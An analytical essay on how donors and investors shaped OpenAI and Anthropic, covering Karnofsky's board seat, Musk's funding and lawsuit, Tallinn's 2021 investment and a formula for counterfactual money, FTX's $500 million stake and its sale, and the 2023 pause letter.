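Karnofsky had one vote on the board. After Musk left in February 2018, the other members were Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist. All three were co-founders, and they could outvote Karnofsky whenever they agreed. He could influence decisions only through persuasion or the prospect of more money.

He seems to have tried the second within months. In September 2017 the founders were discussing whether to turn OpenAI into a company. Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk, wrote to him that Altman had told her the plan had "irked" Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky had potentially offered a more substantial sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. The Verge lists her email among the trial exhibits. The account is second-hand, but Zilis had no obvious reason to invent it, and it is the best evidence that Open Philanthropy used its position to press for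 something specific.

The founders put the plan aside for a while. Musk, who was giving more than Open Philanthropy, had told them that same month that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to the nonprofit. Karnofsky's offer may have helped, but nobody could separate its effect from that of Musk's threat.

In any case, the result did not last. OpenAI had concluded that building artificial general intelligence would take billions of dollars, more than it could raise in donations. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. The new arm raised over $100 million, then $1 billion from Microsoft, whose investment alone was more than thirty times Open Philanthropy's grant. After that, the promise of a larger donation can't have influenced OpenAI much.

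The structure did contain real protections. In a draft term sheet from August 2018, OpenAI told investors that its duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that they would be wise to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Karnofsky was a director while OpenAI worked out the structure and may have argued for these protections. But Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had their own reasons to keep control from investors, having just refused to give it to Musk.

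OpenAI also became less open, but that change began too early to be credited to the board seat. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, since it might turn out to be important to keep some breakthroughs secure. Sutskever had already told Musk in January 2016, more than a year before the grant, that it would make sense to share less as the lab got closer to building AI, and Musk had agreed.

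Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. He had married Daniela Amodei in August 2017, and she later joined OpenAI, so he oversaw his wife's employer for part of his term. He left because she had co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021. Observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her as his successor. She was a director when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

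The way the seat ended points to a weakness in the original plan, which tied Open Philanthropy's influence to one person, Karnofsky. He eventually had to leave the board because of the same personal ties that had helped him get a hearing at OpenAI. A shareholder with a contractual right to name a director could have sent someone else. Karnofsky has described the seat as lasting "a few years", which suggests that Open Philanthropy never had such a right.

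He has said little about what he achieved on the board. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the grant was largely meant to let him take part in OpenAI's early decisions and that this had brought benefits, but he did not name a decision he had changed. He granted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, which is bad if all else is equal, but thought it highly debatable that OpenAI had been a negative force. The defender in the forum discussion said that he had made room for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Another participant recalled hearing that the seat had led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement kept secret, which may be true, but outsiders can't give it much weight.

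The review that Open Philanthropy planned for the end of the three years would have been the natural place to answer the question, but no such review appears to be public. Open Philanthropy had said only that it would carry one out, so it did not break a promise to publish. It was also becoming less keen on publishing reviews in general. In March 2018, Davis wrote in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* that Open Philanthropy had at first tended to assume it would publish an in-depth review of every grant, and explained how its approach was changing. Publishing fewer reviews may be sensible for hundreds of ordinary grants, but it is harder to defend for the largest and most unusual grant in the field.

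### Musk's gifts and his lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI more than Open Philanthropy did, and he cared about control from the start. When Altman suggested a $100 million commitment in October 2015, Musk answered that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. He testified that he went on to give roughly $38 million in quarterly donations and rent for OpenAI's offices, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In a 2023 social media post, he had claimed to have given about $100 million. If the $38 million figure is right, he and Open Philanthropy together supplied half of the cash OpenAI raised in donations.

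In 2017 Musk and the other founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but they could not agree on who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. One draft gave him 51.2% of the equity. Sutskever suggested that Musk appoint three of the six directors, and Musk asked for four. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that the arrangement would open a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, whatever he intended at the time.

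In August, Musk's money manager withheld the usual $5 million quarterly gift with Musk's approval, and in September Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI altogether. If money could buy control of a nonprofit, it should have done so then, but the founders still refused his terms. They had financial motives as well as principled ones. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman had asked himself in private notes what would get him to $1 billion, and had written that accepting Musk's terms would ruin "the economics".

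OpenAI announced in February 2018 that Musk was leaving the board to avoid a future conflict of interest with Tesla. The emails show that he had also proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla and had told the founders that OpenAI was on course for certain failure against Google. He continued to make some smaller payments after he left, including rent.

It is far from clear that OpenAI would have been safer under Musk's control. He often described AI as a threat to humanity, but much of his complaint about OpenAI was that it moved too slowly. In December 2016 he wrote to colleagues that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because its sense of urgency was lower. A donor who is afraid of AI can still use his influence to make a lab go faster if he most fears that a rival will build it first.

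Musk later sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, claiming that they had betrayed the charity he funded. One legal expert told Fortune before the trial that donors give up their money when they donate it, and can only stop giving if they dislike what follows. The main exception is fraud, where the recipient lied to get the gift. Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion. Ruwitch (2026) notes that this money would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, so even a complete victory would not have returned Musk's donations to him.

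On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found that Elon Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the advisory jury deliberated for about two hours and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day. The jury decided that any harm to Musk had happened before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim. According to the verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had wronged him.

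Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge had already indicated that an appeal would be difficult, because the timing of his claims was a question of fact and, she told the court, there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026). In the summer of 2026, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still described the appeal as one Musk had vowed to bring, while his AI company, xAI, was pursuing a separate appeal against OpenAI over trade secrets.

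## Anthropic's first funding round and the argument about replacing other money, 2021

During the pandemic, Jaan Tallinn heard that Dario Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start his own company and contacted him immediately. CzechCrunch reports instead that the founders approached Tallinn, who was one of the first people they asked. Tallinn had known Amodei since 2011 and met him regularly during Amodei's years at OpenAI. According to Semafor, Amodei and his colleagues left partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. Tallinn led the first funding round of their new company, Anthropic.

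Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million for "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people can steer and understand. Amodei said the goal was to make AI systems "more capable, general, and reliable" and then deploy them, though he expected to concentrate on research at first. The investors were therefore paying for more powerful AI as well as safer AI. It would have been hard to fund safety alone, since Anthropic wanted to study it in large models, which it had to build.

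### The investors

The announcement listed Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and "others" as investors. Those named had very different records as donors.

Tallinn had the longest record in AI safety. Six months before the round, Fortune (2020) called him much more obscure than Elon Musk but suggested that he had arguably done the most about the threat from AI. His published list of gifts to AI safety totaled about $170 million by September 2026, according to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*. That is nearly three times the $60 million that Forbes estimates he paid for Anthropic shares in 2021 and 2022 combined. By that estimate, he supplied less than half of the $124 million round he led.

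Moskovitz had already funded Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Anthropic's announcement names him and does not mention Open Philanthropy, so NDTV Profit's claim that he invested through it is probably wrong.

The Center for Emerging Risk Research, which later became Polaris Ventures according to the EA Forum, was the only organisation on the list. As a nonprofit, it can't pay out profits to owners, so any gain on its shares stays with a charity. The returns argument therefore fits it better than the individuals, who could spend their gains however they liked.

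AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* identifies McClave only as being from a company called Infotech. Neither the announcement nor AI Business connects him or Schmidt with safety grants. If they invested for ordinary commercial reasons, some of the money in the round came from the kind of investor Tallinn said he wanted to displace.

### What Anthropic was worth

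Anthropic did not publish a valuation. PitchBook gives $461 million and Äripäev gives $623 million. The $124 million raised would not fully explain this $162 million gap, even if PitchBook's figure excludes it and Äripäev's includes it.

The extra $38 million could be shares set aside for future staff, which only some valuations count, money that investors added on the same terms after the announcement, or early loans that turned into shares. The terms of the round are not public, but $461 million is probably the value before the investment and $623 million the value after it, with some difference in what the two figures include.

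If PitchBook's figure already included the new money, the investors bought 27% of the company rather than about a fifth.

A third figure comes from someone who turned down an invitation to invest in the round and recalled years later that it had valued Anthropic at $1 billion. If that was an early asking price, Anthropic had to accept much less, which would suggest that investors were not very eager. But the figure is weak evidence because it rests on one person's memory.

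### "Money that doesn't care"

If Anthropic would have raised $124 million without Tallinn's money, his investment gave the company nothing extra to spend on chips and researchers. Each share he bought would be one that a less careful investor could not buy, so his investment would change only who made the profit and whom the founders had to listen to.

Tallinn therefore did not want Anthropic's existence to depend on his money. According to Ámbito, that is why he asked Amodei to look for venture-capital offers first. Whether Amodei got one does not seem to be public, which is the most important missing fact about the round.

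Some years later Tallinn defended the investment in an online discussion. He said his critics usually make the mistake of assuming that AI would not be built, or would be built much more slowly, if he did not invest. He argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start if he had stayed out.

He accepted one version of the criticism, writing that it is fair if an investor should choose as though setting a policy for everyone in a similar position. One safety-minded investor who stays out makes little difference to a lab, but if all of them had stayed out in 2021, Anthropic would have lost its lead investor and at least two of the five investors named in its announcement.

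He was also uneasy about Anthropic itself, whose founding he had called "proliferation" even as he welcomed it.

In an April 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Tallinn explained how extra competitors make it harder to slow down. For a while, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had hoped to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use it to make AI safer. Tallinn said this plan failed once OpenAI came along, followed by Anthropic and xAI. With several labs close together, one that slows down on its own drops out of the race while the others carry on.

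Tallinn himself counts Anthropic among the labs that made it harder to slow down. In his defence, OpenAI had started more than five years earlier, and Hassabis's lead was already at risk by 2021. Another defence is the replacement argument that Anthropic would have joined the race without him, which holds only if other investors would have put up the money.

### A formula for the new money

Let $I$ be the amount invested and $d$ the share of it that other people would have supplied anyway. The new money that the lab gets because of the investment is

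$$N = I(1-d).$$

The value of $d$ ranges from 0, if nobody else would have paid and all of the investment is new money, to 1, if others would have supplied everything and the investment adds nothing. The table applies the formula to the whole round and to Tallinn's estimated $60 million, which covers his purchases in both 2021 and 2022.

| Share others would have supplied ($d$) | New money from the $124 million round | New money from Tallinn's $60 million |
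|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $12.4 million | $6 million |
| 0.5 | $62 million | $30 million |
| 0.1 | $111.6 million | $54 million |

The right value of $d$ may differ between the two columns. If Tallinn alone had declined, Moskovitz or Schmidt might have bought more, or a venture fund might have taken his place, so $d$ for his own money is probably high. If every safety-minded investor had declined, Anthropic would have had much more money to replace. One refusal can make little difference. The person who remembered the $1 billion valuation stayed out because he thought Anthropic would add to the risk, and the company still raised its $124 million.

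$d$ is rarely exactly 0 or 1. A venture firm might have liked the founders but thought $124 million was too much for a company with no product. If such firms would have invested $50 million in total, $d$ is about 0.4 and the safety-minded investors added $74 million.

### What the formula leaves out

The investors whom Tallinn displaced may have put their money into other labs instead. Let $r$ be the fraction of displaced money that goes to another lab. The new money for frontier labs as a whole is then

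$$N_{\text{all}} = I\,[1-d(1-r)].$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $r = 0.2$, the $124 million round adds about $35 million to the race, nearly three times the $12.4 million it adds to Anthropic alone. Nobody knows the value of $r$. Venture funds can invest in many things besides AI, so $r$ may have been small in 2021. It is probably larger now that so many funds want AI shares.

The formula also leaves out timing. If a venture firm would have supplied every dollar after three more months of meetings, the formula gives no new money, but the safety-minded investors would still have brought Anthropic's work forward by three months. Founders often save time by raising money from people they already know and trust.

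The terms of the investment may count in Tallinn's favour. He turned down a board seat, telling Hsu that it would have been a conflict of interest and would have got in the way of his work with the Future of Life Institute. A venture firm leading the first round might well have asked for a seat. When Spark Capital led Anthropic's third round in 2023, Anthropic announced that Spark partner Yasmin Razavi was joining the board. Tallinn's investment may therefore have kept venture capitalists off the board for two years. This distinguishes him from a typical investor, though there is no evidence that a venture capitalist on the board in those years would have made Anthropic less safe.

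Endorsement is the hardest effect to measure and may be the largest. Tallinn's involvement signaled to researchers who worried about AI that Anthropic was a respectable place to work. In the online discussion, he said it was plausible, though he wasn't sure, that pointing to such investors had helped with early recruitment. He had thought about this problem at the time and discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and it gave him pause.

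Others in these debates were much more certain. One critic claimed that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because safety people seemed to endorse it, and that this endorsement accounts for a large part of the company's value. That is probably too strong, because working with the team behind GPT-3 was also attractive. But if the claim is even partly true, the effect of Tallinn's investment does not shrink as $d$ rises, because a venture fund that matched his money could not have reassured safety researchers in the same way.

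One person who turned Anthropic down said that one of his main reasons was a suspicion about why it had invited a number of people from effective altruism and the circle around Yudkowsky to invest. He suspected that it wanted their implicit approval. He considered whether it might want their oversight instead, but as he remembered the offer, small investors would hold their shares through a shared fund whose manager would cast all the votes, and the manager was not known for worrying about AI. Such funds are common among start-ups, so the arrangement does not show bad faith, but under it these investors would have lent Anthropic their reputations without getting any votes.

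Somebody replied that Tallinn could have invested and said publicly that it was not an endorsement. Another critic suggested that he should publish his concerns about a company before investing in it, so that engineers considering jobs there could weigh them. This seems a good idea and would take little effort. Tallinn's remark about proliferation appeared in 2023, two years after the round, too late for the people who joined Anthropic at the start. The main difficulty is that a founder may not want an investor who criticises the company on the day of the announcement, and may leave that person out of the next round.

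### Would other investors have paid?

There are good reasons to think $d$ was low. No venture firm led a round until Spark did in 2023, and Spark invested only after one partner urged it to. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round in 2022, and Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Singh reports that Iconiq, which led a $13 billion round in 2025, had earlier declined to invest in Anthropic.

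Investors in 2021 had an obvious reason for caution. In the week of the launch, the newsletter Thoughts in Between wrote that it was almost conventional wisdom that start-ups could not compete directly with DeepMind and OpenAI on general AI. Tallinn knew the founders and believed in the technology. If he really expected no profit, a fund that needed one might have stayed away.

On the other side, investors often back a team before it has a product, and few start-ups have had a team better qualified to build large language models. Anthropic's announcement lists the team's earlier work on GPT-3, on learning from human feedback and on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. At least eleven people had come from OpenAI, including its vice-president of research.

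Tallinn thinks venture firms were missing because the founders did not want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. In his view, Anthropic could certainly have raised the same amount from such firms, perhaps at a better valuation. If he is right, the absence of venture capital in 2021 shows only what the founders preferred. His account fits Amodei's plan to concentrate on research, but Tallinn has an interest in its being true, because it would mean his own money was easier to replace.

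He supports it by pointing to other companies that former OpenAI staff have founded with venture money. The timing weakens this comparison. Anthropic raised its first round 18 months before ChatGPT came out, while some of the best-known examples, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised their money after ChatGPT had made investors eager to fund AI companies.

But the events of 2023 do not prove much about 2021 either. Spark invested in a $450 million round at a valuation of $4.5 billion, seven to ten times the 2021 figure. A fund that hesitated at that price might have invested readily in 2021, when the same stake cost far less.

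The best guess for $d$ is perhaps a little over a half for the whole round, and higher for Tallinn alone. If $d$ was 0.6, the investors together gave Anthropic about $50 million that it would not otherwise have had. That is a lot for a new company, but much less than the $580 million it raised a year later. These estimates are very uncertain, and a single written offer from a venture firm in early 2021 would be stronger evidence than all of this indirect evidence.

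### The same number measures leverage

The amount $I(1-d)$ is also what Anthropic stood to lose if its investors walked away. With $d$ at 0.1, refusing their conditions would have cost the founders $112 million, nearly all of their first budget, so the investors could have asked for a lot, such as a right to block the release of a dangerous model. With $d$ at 0.9, refusing would have cost $12 million, and the founders could have found a less demanding investor.

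A low $d$ therefore strengthens the influence argument but weakens the replacement argument. Tallinn was trying to make his own money easier to replace when he asked Amodei to look for other offers. If Amodei found some, Tallinn could feel better about speeding up AI, but he would also lose much of his leverage.

Tallinn might have had leverage over the founders without adding much money to the race. Leverage depends on how much they would dislike the alternative, and money is only part of that. If they could easily have raised $124 million from venture funds but badly wanted to avoid them, he could have asked for something in return for investing instead. His own account of the founders' motives describes this situation.

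Tallinn seems to have asked for little beyond a board seat for Luke Muehlhauser, and there is no public sign that he demanded a veto or any limit on what Anthropic could build. His experience at DeepMind may have lowered his expectations. According to ERR, Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, said its founders did not want to listen to Tallinn and did not do so. Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 that he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

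He has also described a more modest aim. CzechCrunch quotes him as telling Äripäev that he tries to invest in AI companies simply to be around and talk to people. This kind of influence does not require leverage, and a much smaller investment would probably have been enough.

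## FTX's $500 million in Anthropic and the sale of its shares, 2022–2024

Sam Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's $580 million second funding round, as SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* reported on 29 April 2022. The round was nearly five times the size of the first, and his companies supplied $500 million, or 86% of the total. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh, an FTX executive, also invested, as did Tallinn and two other backers from the first round.

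Anthropic had about 40 staff at the time, so the round raised about $14.5 million per employee. The company planned to spend the money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study the safety of AI models that need a lot of computing power.

Bankman-Fried had already supported OpenAI through Alameda in 2018. He was a prominent effective altruist, as were many of Anthropic's founders, according to The Economist's *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts*. In an interview from prison in October 2026, he told the magazine that Anthropic had been promising but far from a sure bet, and that it "took seriously the duty to have a positive impact". He was hoping for a pardon by then, which gave him a reason to present his motives favorably.

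### When FTX paid, and for how much of Anthropic

Many outlets date the investment to 2021, months before Anthropic announced it. According to Unchained, the managers who took over FTX after its collapse told the bankruptcy court that a subsidiary called Clifton Bay had paid the $500 million in October 2021. The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* gives the same month. The managers had FTX's records, so they are probably right about the payment. Anthropic most likely took FTX's money when the company was less than a year old and announced the round the following spring, once the other investors had joined.

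Reports also differ on who bought the shares. Dagens PS' *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic. Förlorade 372 miljarder*, which relays Financial Times reporting, names Alameda, of which Bankman-Fried owned 90%. Both accounts can be true if Clifton Bay held the shares for Alameda.

As for the price, the journalist Akshita Singh values Anthropic at $3 billion in this round, while the Financial Times figure is about $4 billion. The size of FTX's stake helps to settle the matter. It was 13.56% at first, according to the Ukrainian finance site Минфин's *FTX продала акции Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026). If $500 million bought 13.56% of the company, the whole company was worth

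$$\frac{\$500\text{ million}}{0.1356} \approx \$3.69\text{ billion}$$

after the investment. Singh's $3 billion fits this well if it leaves out the new money, because adding $580 million gives $3.58 billion and a stake of 14%. The Financial Times presumably rounded up. Some articles have FTX buying 8% of Anthropic, but that is roughly what it had left in 2024, after dilution.

Bankman-Fried's companies had paid for about a seventh of Anthropic, but their shares carried no votes.

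### The customers' money

Bankman-Fried moved FTX customers' deposits to Alameda, which spent them. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX was $8 billion short.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* quotes Judge Barrington Parker as writing that Bankman-Fried had been spending customer funds "on real estate, political contributions, and investments". The passage does not name Anthropic, but HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake* lists it among the things he bought with the missing money, so FTX's customers probably financed a frontier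 lab without knowing it.

Bankman-Fried argues that FTX owned enough to repay everyone, given time, and that the rise of Anthropic's shares proves it. The appeals court rejected this argument, holding that he defrauded customers at the moment he transferred their money, even if he sincerely believed he could return it. The writer Molly White explains that a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Kousisis v. United States*, made his argument even harder to make, because it confirmed that tricking someone into a deal with a material lie is fraud. Judge Kaplan compared him to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins. Bankman-Fried cited the Anthropic investment again when he petitioned the Supreme Court in September 2026.

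Bankman-Fried's defence resembles the returns argument because both rely on later profits to make up for an earlier wrong. The resemblance is limited, since Tallinn and Moskovitz invested their own money and deceived nobody. But in both cases the investor imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it, and the profits that might compensate them arrive years later, if at all.

### The Future Fund's grants

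Bankman-Fried was also the main funder of the FTX Future Fund, which made grants to "improve humanity's long-term prospects". It aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June 2022, two months after Anthropic announced its funding round, the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. At least 20 researchers at leading universities received more than $100,000 each.

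*How FTX's collapse impacts AI* (2022) cites a New York Times count in which FTX and its associates gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations, including $500 million to Anthropic. The Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety, the same sum that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI. Bankman-Fried's companies had put almost 17 times as much into Anthropic as the fund had set aside for safety grants. This comparison somewhat overstates the imbalance, because Anthropic also did safety research, but the investment was by far his largest contribution to AI.

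FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned the same day and warned grantees that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. One grantee, Kettnaker, told Reuters of the moment when "this distant piece of world news and my life suddenly interlocked", in a report preserved on Longterm Wiki.

Grantees who had already received their money worried instead about having to return it. Bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company sue to recover certain payments it made before it failed, known as a clawback. Gifts are especially vulnerable to these suits because the recipient gave nothing of equal value in return. A small research group might have spent its grant on salaries by the time a demand for repayment arrived.

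FTX's managers investigated $6.5 million that the company had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that wants governments to treat AI as a danger on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war (Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade*). The Alignment Research Center, another safety group, reportedly returned $1.25 million voluntarily, saying the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse* repeats this claim but marks it as unsupported.

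Grantees faced the threat of a lawsuit for two years. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that FTX's bankruptcy managers had until November 2024 to sue, and that a letter demanding repayment did not extend the deadline. After that, grantees were probably safe unless FTX had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to extend it.

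Other donors replaced some of the lost funding. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers, and made separate grants to affected organisations. This left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Moskovitz, also owned Anthropic shares.

Anthropic was in a much safer position than FTX's grantees because it had given FTX shares in exchange for the $500 million. The managers of FTX's bankruptcy could sell those shares, and Anthropic kept the cash.

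### Selling the shares

The shares now belonged to FTX's *bankruptcy estate*, which holds a failed company's assets for the people it owes. The estate's bankers, Perella Weinberg, were offering the shares to investors by June 2023, according to Semafor's *FTX’s big AI bet could help bail out customers*. They were discussing whether to sell the whole stake at once or keep some in case AI valuations kept rising.

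The estate had recently sold another asset too soon. In March 2023 it gave up rights to 800 million units of an obscure cryptocurrency for $96 million, which would have been worth $730 million within a few months. But waiting to sell the Anthropic shares was also risky, because Anthropic was competing with much bigger companies and might have failed. An investment fund can take that risk with its clients' consent, but FTX's customers had never chosen to invest in an AI company and mostly wanted their money back.

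The estate paused the sale that month. Anthropic was then worth $4.6 billion, so a stake of 12% or 13% would have brought in less than $600 million, little more than FTX had paid.

In February 2024 the FTX estate asked the court for permission to sell its Anthropic shares, by auction or privately. The estate then owned 7.84% of the company, if the total includes shares that Anthropic had promised but not yet issued. The two venture rounds of 2023 would have diluted its earlier 13.56% stake only to about 11.7%. Most of the remaining fall probably came from shares for staff, Amazon and Google. Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion.

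A group of customers objected to the sale, arguing that FTX had bought the shares with misappropriated funds. They dropped the objection on condition that they could later claim the proceeds, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. Judge John Dorsey approved the sale on 22 February. Because of the compromise, he never had to decide whether the shares belonged to the customers or to FTX's creditors in general.

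The estate sold about two thirds of the shares in March for $884 million. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment Company, spent nearly $500 million. It has ties to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company. The trading firm Jane Street bought almost $100 million of shares, and funds run by Fidelity bought more than $44 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, also bought shares.

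About two months later the estate sold the remaining 15 million shares for $452 million, again at $30 a share. G Squared, a venture capital firm, bought 4.5 million of them, and more than a dozen hedge funds and other investors bought most of the rest.

If the estate's 44.54 million shares made up 7.84% of Anthropic, a price of $30 a share valued the company at about $17 billion. That was slightly less than the $18 billion at which other investors valued it in late 2023, according to Singh's account of that funding round. The estate was selling a large block of non-voting shares in a private company, so a small discount was to be expected.

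The two sales raised $1.34 billion, 2.7 times FTX's $500 million investment. The $836 million gain amounts to a return of almost 50% a year over roughly two and a half years. The proceeds went towards repaying creditors under a plan worth between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion, which the court approved in October 2024. The share sales provided about a twelfth of that amount.

Most customers were due at least 118% of what FTX owed them, but the plan valued their holdings at the low cryptocurrency prices of November 2022. They missed the recovery that followed, as Fox Business' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview* points out. They also missed the later rise in Anthropic's shares.

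### What the shares would be worth now

In September 2026 Anthropic split each of its shares into ten, according to iProUP's *FTX vendió su participación en Anthropic para pagar deudas*. A split changes the number of shares without changing what a holder's stake is worth. Multiplying the 2024 share count by the 2026 offer price of $83 would therefore give a tenth of the right answer. FTX's 44.54 million shares became 445.4 million, worth

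$$445.4\text{ million} \times \$83 \approx \$37\text{ billion}$$

at the offer price. In the table, prices before the split are divided by ten to make them comparable.

| Date | Price per share, adjusted for the split | Value of FTX's former shares |
|---|---|---|
| FTX's purchase, 2021 | $1.12 | $500 million |
| Estate's sales, 2024 | $3 | $1.34 billion |
| Offer price, November 2026 | $83 | $37 billion |
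| Close of the first day's trading | $97.17 | $43.3 billion |

The $43.3 billion figure needs no adjustment for dilution, because dilution does not change how many shares a holder has, and the market price already reflects how many exist. Минфин is therefore wrong to warn that the figure ignores dilution.

The Economist makes a more serious mistake when it suggests that the stake might be worth $160 billion. That is 8% of $2 trillion, but later rounds would have diluted FTX's 8% to about 2.5%. The same confusion weakens one reason given for selling quickly in 2024, which was to avoid further dilution. New shares sold at a fair price bring in money that raises the company's value, so a smaller percentage need not mean a less valuable stake. After the sale, the stake's percentage fell by two thirds while its value rose almost 28-fold.

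The estate could not have counted on receiving $37 billion. It would have had to make customers wait more than two years while it held shares in a single risky company, and would then have faced limits on selling, possible taxes and a lower price for so large a block. Any 2024 buyers who kept their shares made very large gains. Some of those gains may do good, such as the Ford Foundation's, but none of the buyers named here had promised to spend theirs on AI safety.

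### FTX and the three arguments

FTX's investment is a hard case for the replacement argument. The share of the money that others would have supplied anyway ($d$) was probably lower than in the first round, because Anthropic needed far more. Even in 2023, when investors were eager for AI shares, the first venture-led round raised $450 million, less than FTX alone had invested. If others would have supplied half of FTX's $500 million, the investment gave Anthropic $250 million of new money, twice what it raised in its first round. The fraud probably increased that amount, because Bankman-Fried would have had less cash to invest without his customers' deposits.

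Bankman-Fried had a great deal of leverage because he was so hard to replace as an investor, yet he took non-voting shares. He may have had some influence through conversations with the founders, but there is no public sign that he changed anything Anthropic did. Any informal influence he had ended with his arrest and did not pass to the buyers of his shares, because it depended on his relationship with the founders.

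Tallinn wanted careful investors to replace careless ones, and the 2024 sale also did the reverse. An estate has to get a good price for its creditors, so it cannot accept a lower bid because the bidder cares about AI safety. Anthropic could do more to influence who bought the shares. Private companies commonly restrict who may buy their shares, and the estate planned to coordinate its sales with Anthropic's own fundraising, according to CoinDesk's *FTX seeks to sell 8% stake in Anthropic for sake of shareholders* (2024). Price and the company's terms decided who got the shares, not the donor's values. Because the shares were non-voting, the new owners probably made little difference to how Anthropic behaved. The main loss was money that might one day have paid for safety work.

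This result weakens the returns argument more than a bad investment would have, because the shares nearly tripled in value and still paid for no safety grants. The Future Fund stopped giving in 2022, when Anthropic's shares were hard to sell, and the later profit went to creditors. A donor whose grants and investments depend on the same fortune can lose both at once.

Defenders of safety-minded investing can reply, largely correctly, that all this was caused by fraud and not by combining investment with grants. The Future Fund would have collapsed in the same week even if FTX had never invested in Anthropic. Customers were better off because Bankman-Fried had bought shares instead of making more grants. The estate could sell the shares for 2.7 times their cost, but it would have had to sue grantees for money they had mostly spent. Nothing comparable has happened to Tallinn's or Moskovitz's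 holdings.

But donors can lose control of their shares without doing anything wrong. They may die, divorce, or run into debt after a business failure, and their heirs or creditors may care only about the price. Giving the shares to a charity early would protect against most of these events. It might not have protected FTX's shares, because the estate could have tried to recover donated shares that Bankman-Fried had bought with his customers' money.

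## The pause letter and the OpenAI board crisis, 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs for a six-month pause. The letter argued that labs should develop powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. Anthropic did not sign, although Tallinn had ties to both Anthropic and the institute. That November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within a week. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

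Tallinn could only try to persuade Anthropic, and he did not get what he wanted. Neither did OpenAI's directors, although they had the legal power to replace the CEO.

### Anthropic's answer to the letter

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Anthropic added in a statement that it was helpful for people to debate different ways of making AI safer. Neither answer addressed whether a pause was a good idea. Anthropic had recently taken $300 million from Google and was trying to catch up with OpenAI, so it also had commercial reasons to avoid the question.

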